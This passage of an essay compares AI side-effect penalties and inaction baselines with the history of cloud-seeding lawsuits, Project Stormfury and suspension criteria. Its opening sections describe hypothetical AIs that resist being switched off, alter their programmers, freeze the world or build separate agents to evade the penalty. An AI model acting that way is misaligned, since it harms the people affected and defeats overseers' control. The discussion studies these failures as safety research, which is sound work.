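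That rule gives a terrible result for Florida. Nobody asked the AI to prevent a hurricane, so the AI should bring the destruction back. Lindner and colleagues suggest a more precise rule, in which the AI may not interfere with anything that results from completing the task. This would protect Florida in Yudkowsky's story, since the sneeze came from reading the AI's answer. It would not protect a town spared by heat from the pumps, because the heat comes from doing the task rather than completing it.

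Krakovna and colleagues would deal with unwanted offsetting by rewarding the AI for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that some tasks, such as cooling a data centre, never reach a finished state. An AI that keeps collecting rewards after finishing its work would also have a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

### An AI that freezes the world

Arbital lists several extreme cases besides Yudkowsky's AI that forces the world back onto its baseline. After curing cancer, an AI might kill enough people to keep the death rate where it was. It might alter its programmers so that they behave as if it had done nothing, or spread across galaxies to keep everything there in its expected state. It might also build a weather-control system so that its later acts no longer disturb the weather.

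Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that the AI can always do nothing. Suppose the task score lies between 0 and 1 and doing nothing has no penalty. The AI then gets at least 0 by doing nothing, so it will never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1. As long as the penalty for schemes that freeze the world is reliably greater than 1, a designer doesn't have to rule out every such scheme.

This is a good reply when doing nothing carries no penalty, but an AI with enough foresight may predict that it does. If the baseline is a world in which nobody switched the AI on, even idling has a large penalty, and a plan to force the weather back to the course it would have taken in that world could have a smaller one.

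The reply also fails if the AI discovers an effect only after acting, as in the Florida story. Staying idle no longer helps, and the AI is still penalized for the difference until it finds a way to remove it.

A designer also cannot assume that the penalty will be high for a plan made solely to keep it low. Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of variables is meant to make such a plan too difficult, but the plan becomes easier as the AI gets better at predicting and steering events.

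### What a stepwise baseline repairs, and what it allows

A stepwise inaction baseline removes much of this problem. By definition, doing nothing incurs no penalty at any step, so Christiano's reply holds even after the AI has acted. The AI is penalized for each act once, when it takes it, and can't reduce its penalty by undoing the act later. Once the sneeze has prevented the hurricane, the new baseline is a Florida without a hurricane, and the AI has no reason to destroy Florida.

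For the same reason, the AI has no incentive to repair its own mistakes. Suppose it starts the pumps on Monday and learns on Wednesday that they have turned a hurricane towards a port. The port will now be ruined if the AI does nothing, so the AI incurs no penalty for letting that happen, whereas diverting the storm would count as a side effect. Krakovna and colleagues found the same fault in the front door example. With a rollout, the robot receives the same penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it plans to close the door afterwards, so once outside it has no reason to go back.

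Measuring side effects against doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper describes an AI driving a car on a winding road, where at any moment doing nothing would lead to a crash. Because the penalty compares the AI's actions with that crash, the AI isn't penalized for spilling coffee all over the car.

A stepwise baseline doesn't stop the AI from steering storms either. Lindner and colleagues argue that the world's high sensitivity to unusual acts, such as firing a weapon, matters less because a penalty can block those acts without interfering with ordinary work. But the AI can steer hurricanes through ordinary work, by choosing among pump schedules. If each start of the pumps gets the maximum penalty, all schedules with the same number of starts get the same total penalty. An AI with good enough forecasts could then pick one that sends a hurricane to a particular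 port, without increasing its penalty.

The incentive to control the weather may remain too. If the AI expects to act a thousand times and incur the maximum penalty each time, it could avoid almost all of those penalties by first building a machine that damps small disturbances in the air, so that starting the pumps would no longer change the weather. Building the machine would incur the same penalty as starting the pumps, since both acts already receive the maximum.

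Attainable utility preservation offers some protection against this, because it penalizes gains in the AI's abilities, and the machine could increase them greatly. But Naiff and Goel describe a loophole that Armstrong had pointed out. The formula measures only the AI's own abilities, so the AI can avoid the penalty by building a separate agent that it doesn't control, such as a machine that holds the weather steady on its own.

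## How has blame been settled when bad weather followed cloud seeding?

Courts and official inquiries have faced a human version of this problem since the late 1940s. Several times, people who lost crops, homes or relatives in a flood or hailstorm after cloud seeding have blamed the crew. They have rarely succeeded. According to the law professor Ray Jay Davis in *The June 1972 Black Hills Flood and the Law*, everyone who had sued a cloud seeder for damages by 1988 had failed.

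Some of these plaintiffs lost because they couldn't prove that the seeding had changed the weather. Others lost on procedure or on a point of law before anyone argued about the weather.

### How much difference seeding makes

Water in a cloud can stay liquid well below 0°C if it has nothing to freeze onto. Natural dust usually starts freezing it only below about −10 or −12°C, but silver iodide works at −3 or −4°C, according to *Proof of Legal Causation in Weather Modification Litigation*. The ice crystals then grow and fall as snow or rain. Crews can also seed warmer clouds with salt, whose grains gather water and become large drops that sweep up smaller ones. To suppress hail, they add enough particles to spread the water among many small pieces of ice, so that few large hailstones form.

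The clearest measurements come from SNOWIE, a 2017 experiment over the mountains of Idaho. An aircraft released silver iodide as it flew back and forth across the wind. Ice crystals can have a radar signature up to a thousand times larger than that of liquid droplets, according to EARTH Magazine's *From silver to snow*, so the researchers could watch the new snow form and drift downwind.

Friedrich, Ikeda and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying snowfall from orographic cloud seeding*, worked out how much snow fell on three of these occasions. Twenty minutes of seeding produced about 120,000 cubic metres of water, 86 minutes produced 240,000 and 24 minutes produced 340,000. This was very little once spread over the ground, where gauges rose by 0.05 to 0.3 millimetres as the seeded snow passed over. In another 18 attempts, the effects were harder to detect and the seeding may not have worked,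 according to *Scientists demonstrate that cloud seeding can generate snowfall*, an announcement from the US research consortium UCAR.

It helped that hardly any snow was falling naturally. Most of the time, seeders choose clouds that may well rain or snow anyway, and then they have to compare seeded storms with unseeded ones. Storms differ so much that this usually settles nothing. Suppose that seeding adds 10% to a storm's rain, and that the natural spread between storms (the standard deviation) is as large as their average. With n storms of each kind, chance alone typically makes the two averages differ by a fraction √(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard, researchers need the 10% to be about 2.8 times that fraction, so

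n = 2 × (2.8 / 0.10)² ≈ 1,600

Measuring the average effect of seeding would take about 1,600 seeded storms and 1,600 unseeded ones. Even then, researchers couldn't tell a farmer whether seeding had caused a particular storm.

### General Electric and New York

Cloud seeding raised fears of lawsuits almost from the start. In 1946 Vincent Schaefer of General Electric discovered that dry ice makes supercooled water freeze. That winter the company's researchers treated some clouds near Schenectady, New York, and so much snow fell that it snarled traffic, caused accidents and kept shoppers at home. It would have been hard to prove that the dry ice was responsible, but Time's *Weather or Not* reports that General Electric had "a serious scare", because a big, rich company would tempt lawyers. The company was much relieved when the Army took up the work in 1947 as Project Cirrus.

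On 13 October 1947, an Air Force bomber dropped crushed dry ice into a hurricane 415 miles east of Jacksonville, Florida, "just to see what would happen", according to NOAA's *70th Anniversary of the first hurricane seeding experiment*. The storm then turned towards land and struck near Savannah, Georgia. Many people blamed the seeding, but no court ever ruled on whether they were right.

The next dispute arose in New York City, which hired the meteorologist Wallace Howell during a severe drought to make rain over its reservoirs in the Catskill Mountains. The owners of a resort there asked a court to stop the experiments before any harm had occurred, saying that floods and bad weather would ruin their business. In *Slutsky v. City of New York* (1950), Judge Pecora refused because the owners had no property rights in the clouds, the dangers they feared were "purely speculative", and about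 ten million people needed water. He also relied on the city's experts, who had sworn that rainfall could probably be "both induced and controlled".

That evidence soon became a problem for the city. Howell's work coincided with very heavy rain, and by late 1951 Catskill towns and residents had filed 169 claims against the city, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Howell Rainmaking Brings Suits Of 2 Million Dollars Against NYC* (1951). Communities put their storm damage at $2,138,510. The city was now paying people to show that Howell, whom it had hired to make rain, had failed.

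This switch is a recurring problem with seeders' evidence, because they have reason to tell customers that seeding works and courts that it does nothing. Davis and St.-Amand warned seeders that opposing lawyers would use their earlier boasts against them.

### The Texas ranchers who won

The most successful plaintiffs complained of losing rain. In the 1950s, farmers around Fort Stockton in west Texas hired a company to suppress the hail that damaged their crops. Its aircraft seeded clouds over the Davis Mountains, where the hailstorms seemed to begin. Ranchers under those clouds said the aircraft were destroying their rain.

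Eleven witnesses for the ranchers testified that thunderheads had looked certain to bring rain, but that only wisps remained within 10 to 20 minutes of an aircraft's arrival. Two experts said that seeding could not destroy a promising rain cloud, while a third said that too much seeding could. The trial judge believed the ranchers and banned the seeding until a full trial.

The Court of Civil Appeals of Texas, in *Southwest Weather Research, Inc. v. Duncan* (1958), upheld the ban but limited it to the air over the ranchers' own land, reasoning that a landowner "is entitled to such precipitation as Nature deigns to bestow". In a companion case, *Southwest Weather Research, Inc. v. Rounsaville* (1958), the same court lifted the ban for land whose owners had offered no testimony of damage. The state's supreme court upheld both orders, but Norvell (1959), in *Southwest Weather Research, Inc.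 v. Jones*, stressed that they only preserved the existing situation until the courts could properly consider the "complicated scientific problems".

So the ranchers had to meet a much lower standard than someone seeking damages. The higher courts asked only whether the trial judge had acted reasonably on conflicting evidence. The harm the ranchers described was also unusually easy to link to its supposed cause, because it happened overhead and within minutes. But clouds often break up on their own. One witness blamed the aircraft because rain fell on only half of a ranch, which is common where showers are scattered.

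A later group of opponents in Texas was less successful. In 1974 it asked a court to ban seeding, relying on the ranchers' cases. The company's experts testified that seeding had not reduced the rain, and its lawyers argued that a newer law allowing licensed seeding had replaced the old rulings. The judge sided with the company.

### Yuba City, where the levees decided the case

In December 1955 a storm flooded northern California. Levees broke at Yuba City, where the Feather and Yuba rivers meet, causing about $65 million of damage. The floods killed 74 people, 34 of them along the Feather River, according to NOAA's *December 1955 Flood*.

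An electricity company, Pacific Gas and Electric, had hired North American Weather Consultants to seed clouds in the mountains. One of the three seeding sites was in the Feather River's watershed. *The Yuba City Flood* (Mann, 1968) is a case study of the litigation that followed, in which property owners sued both companies. The owners argued that the companies had been careless and had added to the water coming down the river. They also argued that seeding was so dangerous that the companies should pay for any harm it caused, even if they had not been careless, a rule called strict liability.

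The firm had stopped seeding in that watershed three days before the levees broke. The case began in 1958, and a judge sitting without a jury cleared both companies in April 1964, according to the abstract of the case study. The property owners did win against the state of California, which had built the levees. Under California law, a government must compensate people for damage caused by the lawful use of its powers.

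That claim against the state didn't depend on what caused the rain, because the levees had failed whether the storm was natural, seeded or both. A court can ask who was responsible for protecting people from a storm even if it can't determine what caused it.

The three-day gap matters less to the claim than it first appears, because the owners' main theory was that earlier seeding had put extra water into the watershed, and that water could still have been there after the seeding stopped. But the seeding would have to have added enough water to matter, and even the amount produced in the largest SNOWIE case would be barely noticeable in a flood of that size.

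### Five and a half grams of silver iodide

A rare jury trial in Michigan examined cause in much more detail. On 11 July 1972, rain and hail ruined the crops of a farmer named Michael Reinbold, who put the loss at $37,500. Reinbold sued the company of Irving Krick, a well-known commercial seeder. One of Krick's generators, 145 miles away, had run from midnight until 11 that morning and released 5.5 grams of silver iodide. Davis and St.-Amand give the fullest account of the trial, though St.-Amand had testified for the defence.

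Reinbold had to show that the silver iodide reached his farm in time, and that the storm would have been less severe without it. Reinbold's main expert, J. Vern Hales, calculated that if the wind began carrying the particles east at eight in the morning, they would have arrived in time, with 32 to 92 in each cubic metre of cloud. Krick replied that a layer of warm air had trapped them near the ground until at least half past ten. St.-Amand added that natural particles would have far outnumbered them anyway.

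Hales also treated the storm's severity as evidence that it was unnatural. It had filled a five-inch rain gauge in a region where climate records suggested that a three-inch storm should occur less than once a century. The defence had a good answer in the radar data, which showed tall storm clouds scattered across the central United States that day, many of them in places Krick's silver iodide could not have reached. Five days later, when nobody was seeding in Michigan, hail fell on the same county in a strip 20 miles long.

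The defence also showed the jury a small vial holding five grams of silver iodide, roughly the generator's whole output. Davis and St.-Amand thought only "the wildest stretch of imagination" could connect so little powder with a hailstorm, and the jury found for Krick.

The vial proved less than it seemed to, because in a chaotic atmosphere the size of a disturbance does not limit the size of its eventual effects. The widespread storms were much better evidence, because they showed that severe hail was quite likely that day even without Krick's seeding.

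### Rapid City

The deadliest case had begun a month earlier. On the afternoon of 9 June 1972, researchers from the South Dakota School of Mines and Technology made two flights near Rapid City and released powdered salt into clouds. The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency, was funding the research. That night a flash flood came down Rapid Creek and killed 238 people.

*The Aftermath of the 1972 Rapid City Flood* describes the dispute over the seeding flights. Arnett Dennis, who wrote it, was a member of the institute that had made them. Within days, the institute's director told the state that the storms that caused the flood had never been seeded. Others disagreed, including Krick, who wrote to a farming editor that the seeding had "quite possibly triggered the chain of events". Less than four weeks later, Krick's own seeding generator was running in Michigan.

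The scientists who defended the flights argued mainly that any contribution from seeding was small compared with the storm. According to Dennis, in *Cloud Seeding and the Rapid City Flood of 1972*, radar showed that the two seeded groups of clouds produced about 6,000 acre-feet of rain, while between 400,000 and 500,000 acre-feet fell on the Black Hills that day. Even if seeding had produced all the rain from those clouds, it would have accounted for no more than 1.5% of the total. The storm had also drawn in at least 40,000 kilograms of natural salt in large grains, mostly from the sea, while stray salt from the flights could have added at most tens of kilograms.

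They also relied on distance and timing. One critic had linked two areas of especially heavy rain, one north of the creek and one south, to the two flights. Dennis calculated that the effects of the first flight would have had to move southwest at two metres a second and those of the second northwest at five, but the clouds were moving northwest at 10 to 15.

The remaining argument was about how salt affects clouds. Salt changes how readily the water in a cloud becomes rain, not how much water condenses. It might have warmed the air at the base of the cloud by 0.1°C, on generous assumptions, but the aircraft had found rising air about 1°C warmer than its surroundings without any warming from salt.

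A statistical comparison was much less useful. The institute had a formula, based on other clouds in the project, that predicted a cloud's rainfall from its height. It predicted about 3,800 kilotonnes of rain from the first seeded group, which produced 1,600, and 5,000 from the second, which produced 5,500. Taken at face value, the same treatment on the same afternoon more than halved the rain from one group and increased it by a tenth from the other. Dennis reasonably rejected this reading, since the rainfall estimates alone could be wrong by 25 to 50% and cloud height explained only about half of the variation in rainfall between clouds.

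Natural floods soon weakened the plaintiffs' case too. In June 1976, serious floods hit the northern Black Hills with no known seeding, and a judge asked the plaintiffs' lawyers to explain them. They replied that the 1972 rain had been more concentrated, so it was unlikely to be natural. Six weeks later, the same kind of weather caused the Big Thompson flood in Colorado, again with no obvious human involvement.

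### The lawsuit that never reached the weather

Relatives of five people who died in the flood sued the United States in 1975. They wanted to sue on behalf of all the victims, but a judge refused in 1976 and an appeal court agreed. Heaney (1977) explained in *Lunsford v. United States* that federal law required each victim to file a claim for a definite sum first. The few plaintiffs who had done so could continue, but would have had to pay for a complicated trial themselves. The Yuba City trial had cost at least $300,000.

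The government also argued that a 1928 law protected it from any claim for flood damage. Courts elsewhere had withheld this protection when government negligence was the only cause of a flood. Heaney rejected that approach because it would lead courts into a "morass" of contributing and intervening causes. The appeal court left open how far the protection went and sent the case back for trial. Davis records in *Federal Liability for Negligent Maintenance of Weather Modification Equipment* that the plaintiffs never took the case to trial. A judge dismissed it in 1982, before anyone had argued in court about whether the salt caused the flood.

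Foresight did come up in private. On the day of the flood, Dennis had suggested cancelling the second flight because forecasters expected heavy rain that night. The team went ahead but avoided the Black Hills, and the seeded clouds then moved into the hills. Defence lawyers later said that the team would have been in a stronger position if nobody had raised the matter. Having dimly foreseen the danger and taken inadequate precautions looked worse than having foreseen nothing and taken none.

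A case in Los Angeles also ended without a finding about cause. After floods in 1978, a church claimed that the county's seeding had helped cause them. The trial court dismissed the claim because it relied on strict liability, and Davis suspects the court wanted to hold seeders liable only when they had been careless.

| Dispute | Complaint | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1950 | Floods and bad weather to come | Seeding continued | No right to the clouds; speculative harm; need for water |
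| West Texas, 1958–59 | Lost rain | Temporary ban over the ranchers' land | Eyewitnesses, and a low bar for temporary orders |
| Yuba City, 1955–64 | Flood | Seeders cleared, state liable | The state had built the levees |
| Michigan, 1972–74 | Hail and rain | Seeder cleared | No convincing proof of cause |
| Rapid City, 1972–82 | Flood | Case dismissed | Rules for suing the government |
| Los Angeles, 1978 | Flood | Seeding claim dismissed | Strict liability did not apply |

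The accusations have continued despite losses in court. A law review essay, *California Wildfires and the Legal Implications of Cloudseeding* (2025), states as a fact that the seeding made the creek at Rapid City overflow, but its footnote cites Dennis, who argued the opposite. The essay also reports that Tennessee's senate passed a bill in 2024 against releasing chemicals to affect the weather.

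### Would the flood have come anyway?

South Dakota's governor had wanted an independent opinion on the flood. The resulting board concluded that the day would have ended no differently if nobody had seeded any clouds. The board had no way to compare what happened with what would have happened without seeding, so it inferred this from the weather that day, earlier floods on the creek and the small amount of salt used in the seeding.

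Those facts make it very unlikely that the salt contributed directly to the flood. Dennis admitted that they don't exclude a chaotic effect. For example, the seeding might have started a downdraft early in one cloud, which then affected later clouds. Nobody could prove that it hadn't. But small disturbances need time to grow, so one could just as reasonably blame seeding somewhere else in the western United States several days earlier. Krick had suggested a link between the seeding of an Atlantic hurricane in 1969 and later floods in Tunisia. Dennis pointed out that if such links were grounds for stopping an activity, nearly all the world's flights, farms and petrochemical plants would have to stop too.

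The same reasoning applies to the Texas flood of July 2025. Two days earlier, a company had released about 70 grams of silver iodide far from the area that flooded. The amount and the distance are good evidence that the release did not supply the water or make a flood noticeably more likely, but weaker evidence that exactly the same storm would have come without it. Tiny differences can rearrange storm clouds within hours, so two days might be long enough for 70 grams of silver iodide, or a passing airliner, to affect which valley received the heaviest rain.

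### What a rerun without the seeding would add

Dennis suggested that a better test for Rapid City would be whether the flood was already "locked in" before the flights. Researchers could run an ensemble of simulations in a detailed weather model, starting from that morning's conditions. If major storms developed throughout the ensemble, that would be solid evidence that the afternoon's seeding had not caused the flood. Researchers have since simulated the storm in a regional model, and Dennis thought the results were promising for flood forecasting.

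A better forecaster could run the ensemble twice, with and without the salt. Suppose it ran 1,000 forecasts of each kind. These numbers are invented:

| Floods without salt | Floods with salt | What the forecasts suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 900 | The flood was probably coming anyway |
| 5 | 50 | The salt made a flood ten times as likely |
| 5 | 5 | A flood was very unlikely, and the salt did not change the odds |

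The last result creates a problem for the usual legal test. In a civil case, a plaintiff generally has to show that, without the defendant's act, the harm more likely than not would have been avoided. Suppose the salt had time to reshuffle the storms completely, so that the weather with seeding is statistically independent of the weather without it. If a flood follows the seeding, the chance that one would also have happened without the salt is 0.5%, so there is a 99.5% chance that the flood would not have happened without the salt.

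If someone could work out what the weather would have been without seeding, the plaintiffs would easily win against a crew that had not made a flood any more likely. They could win just as easily against anyone who had driven a tractor at the right time, and the rarer the disaster, the stronger their case would be. Courts have avoided this result so far partly because nobody can work out what the unseeded weather would have been.

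Comparing the odds avoids it. If the chance of a flood is p₀ without seeding and p₁ with it, then the share of floods that the seeding adds is

1 − p₀/p₁

The share of the flood risk due to seeding is zero in the last row and 90% in the middle row. It exceeds one half only if seeding more than doubles the chance of a flood. Armstrong likewise wanted penalties to compare two probability estimates.

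The law review essay applies a looser version of this idea. It collects estimates that seeding increases rain or snow by 2% to nearly 29%, and treats them all as falling far short of the 51% that the but-for test requires. But a modest percentage increase in rain can produce a much larger percentage increase in the chance of a flood. Suppose that storm totals follow an exponential distribution and that a river floods when a storm brings at least eight times the average rain. Without seeding, that happens in about one storm out of 3,000. If seeding adds 10% to every storm, it happens in about one out of 1,400. The risk has more than doubled, so the plaintiff would pass the test.

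Seeding probably doesn't add the same percentage of rain to every storm, though. Dennis notes that in the South Dakota project's 1969 and 1970 results, the apparent percentage increase shrank as clouds got larger. If this holds in general, seeding matters least in the storms that cause floods.

A forecaster with nearly perfect knowledge of the starting conditions would get a single outcome from each of its two ensembles instead of odds. It could then show that the salt turned a dry evening into a flood. That would settle the but-for question, but it would not show that the crew was reckless, since the crew could not have known. Whether such an effect deserves blame is a question for philosophers as well as courts.

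### Who could check the forecast?

Nobody can measure the rain that would have fallen without the seeding, so a court would have to trust the forecaster. A good record of ordinary forecasts would not be enough to justify that trust. The experiment by Hassanzadeh and colleagues showed that a model can forecast well and still badly underestimate how fast small differences grow, so a forecaster could pass every test on real weather and still be wrong about what the seeding salt did.

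Randomized trials could partly check the forecaster's predictions. If crews seeded some suitable clouds and left others alone, as the South Dakota project did, researchers could compare the predicted average effect with the measured one. They could also use radar to check the first steps in the predicted chain of events, such as whether ice formed where the forecaster expected it. Neither method could confirm the forecaster's conclusion about a particular flood.

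The people who understand the forecast may also have a stake in the result. The board on the Rapid City flood had three members. Its chair, St.-Amand, testified for Krick two years later. Davis was active in the seeders' professional association. The third, Robert Elliott, was the long-time president of North American Weather Consultants, the firm that Yuba City's property owners had sued. Their conclusion was probably right, but critics had some reason to want a second opinion. When the plaintiffs sought their own experts, at least two professors of meteorology declined to testify that seeding could have caused the flood.

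Some lawyers have proposed making the seeder pay unless it can prove it did no harm. *California Wildfires and the Legal Implications of Cloudseeding* calls this too harsh, because a seeder could almost never prove it. An AI that could forecast the weather with and without its own acts could offer such proof. But if no one else could forecast as accurately, the court would have to trust the defendant's forecasts.

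## What have forecasts obliged people to do before changing the weather?

Lawsuits over cloud seeding come after a storm has done its damage. Other rules apply beforehand and forbid crews to seed when the forecast is that a hurricane may reach land or a river may flood. These rules are easier to apply than a legal test of cause because they require only a forecast of what the weather will do anyway, so nobody has to work out what seeding would do to the storm.

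### Project Stormfury's 10% rule

From 1962 to 1983, the US government ran Project Stormfury, which tried to weaken hurricanes by dropping silver iodide from aircraft into the clouds around the eye. This was supposed to freeze water in the clouds, releasing heat that would change the pressure around the centre and slow the strongest winds. According to *Project Stormfury hypothesis*, seeding could cut the top wind speed by 10 to 15% and the damage by 20 to 60%, with no detectable effect on the storm's path or total rainfall.

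U.S. Navy and NOAA's *Project Stormfury* (1970) describes a rule the project adopted in 1967, under which crews could seed a hurricane only if the forecast gave a 10% or smaller chance that its centre would come within 50 miles of populated land in the next 24 hours. One reason was that a storm seeded far out at sea would have returned to its natural state before it reached anyone. The other was that land changes a hurricane so much that it would hide the effects of seeding.

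The first reason assumes that the effects of seeding wear off. A rough calculation by Robert Sheets, a meteorologist on the project, supports this for the silver iodide itself. If air flows into a hurricane at about 10 knots, it replaces everything within 60 nautical miles of the centre in 18 hours. But in a chaotic atmosphere, a small change in the storm's path can keep growing after the silver iodide has gone. The rule covered only effects that fade, even though Edward Lorenz sat on the panel that advised the project on which storms to seed.

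The rule also left the project with few storms. William Mallinger, another of its meteorologists, checked the tracks of hurricanes from 1954 to 1969 and found 34 that crews could have seeded between August and October, or about two a year. None qualified in 1967 or 1968. A time limit of 18 hours would have added eight hurricanes, and a limit of 12 hours another three. Raising the permitted risk from 10% to 25% or even 50% would have made little difference. Shortening the time limit would have helped more because the region where a storm might be shrinks quickly as the forecast gets shorter. Mallinger advised keeping the 10% limit anyway because it was "advantageous politically until we really understand the effects".

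The project cut the limit to 18 hours for 1970, but no hurricane qualified that year, according to the U.S. Navy and NOAA's *Project STORMFURY* (1971). By then its crews had seeded only two hurricanes since 1962, Beulah in 1963 and Debbie in 1969.

Seeding seemed to weaken Hurricane Debbie. Aircraft seeded it five times on 18 August 1969, and its strongest winds fell by 31%. After the winds recovered, aircraft seeded it again on 20 August, and the winds fell by 15%. Hurricanes also change that much by themselves, so Sheets compared the hypothesis that seeding does nothing with the hypothesis that it lowers the winds by 10% on average, assuming the same natural variation in both cases. The Debbie results multiplied the odds in favour of the second hypothesis by about 11. Someone who had given it a 50% chance should now give it 92%, and a sceptic who had given it 10% should now give it 56%.

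With a few more storms to study, the sceptic and the believer would have come close to agreeing. The rule protected people from a risk nobody understood, but it also slowed the research that could have shown how large the risk was.

### The decision to seed hurricanes

After Debbie, officials had to consider seeding a hurricane heading for the coast, which the rule forbade. The government asked the Stanford Research Institute to analyse the choice. Ronald Howard, James Matheson and Warner North published the results in 1972 as *The Decision to Seed Hurricanes*.

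They imagined a hurricane 12 hours from land that would cause $100 million of damage if its winds stayed the same. Damage rises steeply with wind speed. If w₀ is the speed now and w is the speed at landfall, the damage in millions of dollars is

D = 100 × (w/w₀)^4.36

Winds 16% faster therefore nearly double the damage, and winds 16% slower cut it by more than half.

Before Hurricane Debbie, Howard and colleagues gave a 15% probability that seeding weakens hurricanes, 75% that it has no effect and 10% that it strengthens them. After Debbie, the figures were 49%, 49% and 2%. They combined these probabilities with the natural variation in wind speed to get the odds for seeded and unseeded storms. The last column shows an extra charge on damage from a seeded storm.

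| Change in wind before landfall | Damage ($ million) | Probability if left alone | Probability if seeded | Extra charge if seeded (share of damage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 25% or more | 336 | 5.4% | 3.8% | 50% |
| Rises by 10 to 25% | 191 | 20.6% | 14.3% | 30% |
| Changes by less than 10% | 100 | 48.0% | 39.2% | 5% |
| Falls by 10 to 25% | 47 | 20.6% | 25.5% | None |
| Falls by 25% or more | 16 | 5.4% | 17.2% | None |

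Without the charge, the expected loss is about $116 million if nobody seeds the storm and $94 million if somebody does, including the $250,000 cost of seeding. Seeding also makes every level of serious damage less likely, so it looks clearly better on these numbers.

Officials would see seeding differently, because a seeded storm still has an 18% chance of strengthening by at least 10% before landfall. The chance is 26% without seeding, but if a seeded hurricane got worse, people on the coast would see only that the government had interfered with it first. Howard and colleagues used the term "government responsibility cost" for the lawsuits and public anger that follow when a storm does damage after the government has seeded it.

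With the charges in the table, the expected loss from seeding rises by about $17 million, to $111 million, which is still slightly less than the expected loss from not seeding. To reverse the decision, the expected charge would have to exceed about $22 million. This would require raising each percentage in the last column by about a third, so that, for example, the government paid an extra 66% on the worst storms, or imposing a flat charge of 23% on all damage from seeded storms.

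Howard and colleagues thought officials would still be responsible if they did nothing, because forbidding the seeding is also a decision and exposes people to a higher risk of severe damage.

### How the charge compares with a side-effect penalty

The responsibility cost resembles a side-effect penalty measured against inaction, because it adds nothing if the storm is left alone. A hurricane that does $191 million of damage counts as $248 million if someone seeded it, but otherwise stays at $191 million.

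The responsibility cost depends on how the storm has changed since the crew seeded it, because that is the change people can see. In side-effect penalty terms, its baseline is the starting state. A belief-based penalty would instead compare the odds with and without seeding. Seeding makes a stronger storm less likely, so such a penalty would be zero if it counted only increases in the chance of harm.

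Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty would not be zero, because it counts changes of every kind. In this example, the largest change that seeding makes to any probability is a rise of 17 percentage points in the chance that the winds drop by at least 10%. The penalty would then apply to the benefit, the weaker winds, unless the designer had made weakening the storm part of the task.

According to NOAA, observations of unseeded hurricanes in the mid-1980s showed that they contain too much natural ice and too little supercooled water for seeding to work well. The apparent successes of the 1960s were probably natural changes. If seeding doesn't change the odds, the government would still expect to pay, by the same schedule, about $23 million in responsibility costs for each storm it seeded, all of it for changes that seeding didn't cause.

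Klima (2011), in *Does Tropical Cyclone Modification Make Sense?*, studied how Florida residents would react to attempts to change a hurricane. Residents expected such attempts to alter a storm's path, though not necessarily its strength. They reported less anger when the path stayed the same and the damage was no worse than projected, which suggests that people use the forecast as their baseline. Residents who recognized that hurricane forecasts are uncertain were angrier with the scientists, so explaining the uncertainty might not protect anyone from blame.

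Howard and colleagues were right to account for that public anger when advising a government, because a government has to deal with it. A designer choosing a penalty for an AI has more freedom, and copying the public's reaction would penalize the AI for storms it hadn't made more likely.

Officials never had to test the recommendation on a threatened coast. Stormfury had already seeded its last hurricane, Ginger, in 1971.

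### When a modern crew has to stop

Most cloud seeding today aims to add rain or snow, and the obvious danger is making a flood worse. Programmes therefore publish suspension criteria, the conditions under which crews must stop. At the Desert Research Institute (DRI) in Nevada, crews may start seeding when suitable clouds are forecast within three hours, but the suspension criteria always take priority, according to DRI's *Cloud Seeding Operations Criteria*.

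Idaho Power's *Cloud Seeding Program Suspension Criteria* (2025) gives one electricity company's actual thresholds. The company seeds winter storms to build up mountain snow, which later feeds its hydroelectric dams. Too much snow can cause a flood when it melts, so crews stop if the water stored in the snow passes a certain share of the average for 1 April:

| Date | Snow water at which seeding stops (share of 1 April average) |
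|---|---|
| 1 January | 95% |
| 1 February | 110% |
| 1 March | 125% |
| 1 April | 140% |

When the first threshold is reached, the mountains already hold nearly a whole winter's snow, and three months of winter remain. Crews may start again if the figure drops back below the threshold.

The company also stops seeding in the Payette basin if any of four river gauges reaches flood level, or if forecasters expect it to within 24 hours. Flood level on the Payette River near Emmett is a height of 10.51 feet or a flow of 16,000 cubic feet a second. The company also stops if the National Weather Service issues a severe weather warning, whether for winds of 50 knots, hailstones at least three-quarters of an inch wide or a tornado. If a storm meets any of the criteria during a flight, the crew has to stop immediately.

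Warnings are a better trigger for suspending seeding than severe weather watches, which forecasters issue earlier and for larger areas. Many watches are not followed by severe weather, so a programme that stopped for all of them would lose many of its best seeding days. It could also have to justify seeding on a day without a watch if a tornado followed.

These thresholds are partly a matter of judgement. *A Proposal for a Change in Winter Snowpack Suspension Criteria* describes a largely unsuccessful attempt in Utah to find how much snow had preceded past floods. It proposes a threshold at the 95th percentile, an amount of snow that occurs about once in 20 years. That much snow guarantees plenty of water for the year and is well below the once-in-a-century event for which many towns design their storm drains. The argument about water supply is the stronger one, because more snow is worth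 little in a very wet year, so a crew gives up almost nothing by stopping, even if the seeding would have been harmless.

Idaho Power may also stop seeding in conditions that "might be perceived" by the public as hazardous. This is another form of responsibility cost, because the company would rather lose a day's seeding than explain why its aircraft were flying before a disaster.

According to the *Annual Cloud Seeding Report 2023 24* (2024) from SAWPA, the water authority for the Santa Ana River, the criteria led a programme in southern California to suspend seeding from 3 to 8 February 2024. During that period, a band of very wet air brought heavy rain and snow to much of the state and significant flooding to some areas. The programme seeded 13 storms in the winter of 2023–24.

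Rainmaker, the company that had seeded two clouds in Texas before the flood of July 2025, described a similar decision. Its chief executive, Augustus Doricko, said its meteorologists noticed unusually moist air moving in after the flight on 2 July and suspended operations before the National Weather Service issued its flash flood warning. The company had an obvious interest in giving this account. If it is accurate, the crew relied on its own reading of the weather and stopped earlier than a rule based on official warnings would have required.

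Outsiders can check whether a crew has obeyed such criteria, because the forecasts and river levels are public. But the criteria cover only about a day ahead, and only water that seeding might add to a flood. Under them, a crew could seed on a calm day even if this happened to send a storm into a town a week later. Operators have not had to stop for effects like that, because none of them could foresee them.

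### What the law expects of someone who knows more

The more general rule for someone who foresees such a consequence comes from negligence law. A person is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care, and what care is reasonable depends on which harms they could have foreseen.

The best-known example is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Railway guards pushed a man onto a moving train, and he dropped a small package wrapped in newspaper. The fireworks inside exploded, and some scales at the other end of the platform fell on a woman named Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court ruled against her. The push had caused her injury, but nothing about the package suggested a danger to somebody standing that far away, so the guards had no duty to protect her from it.

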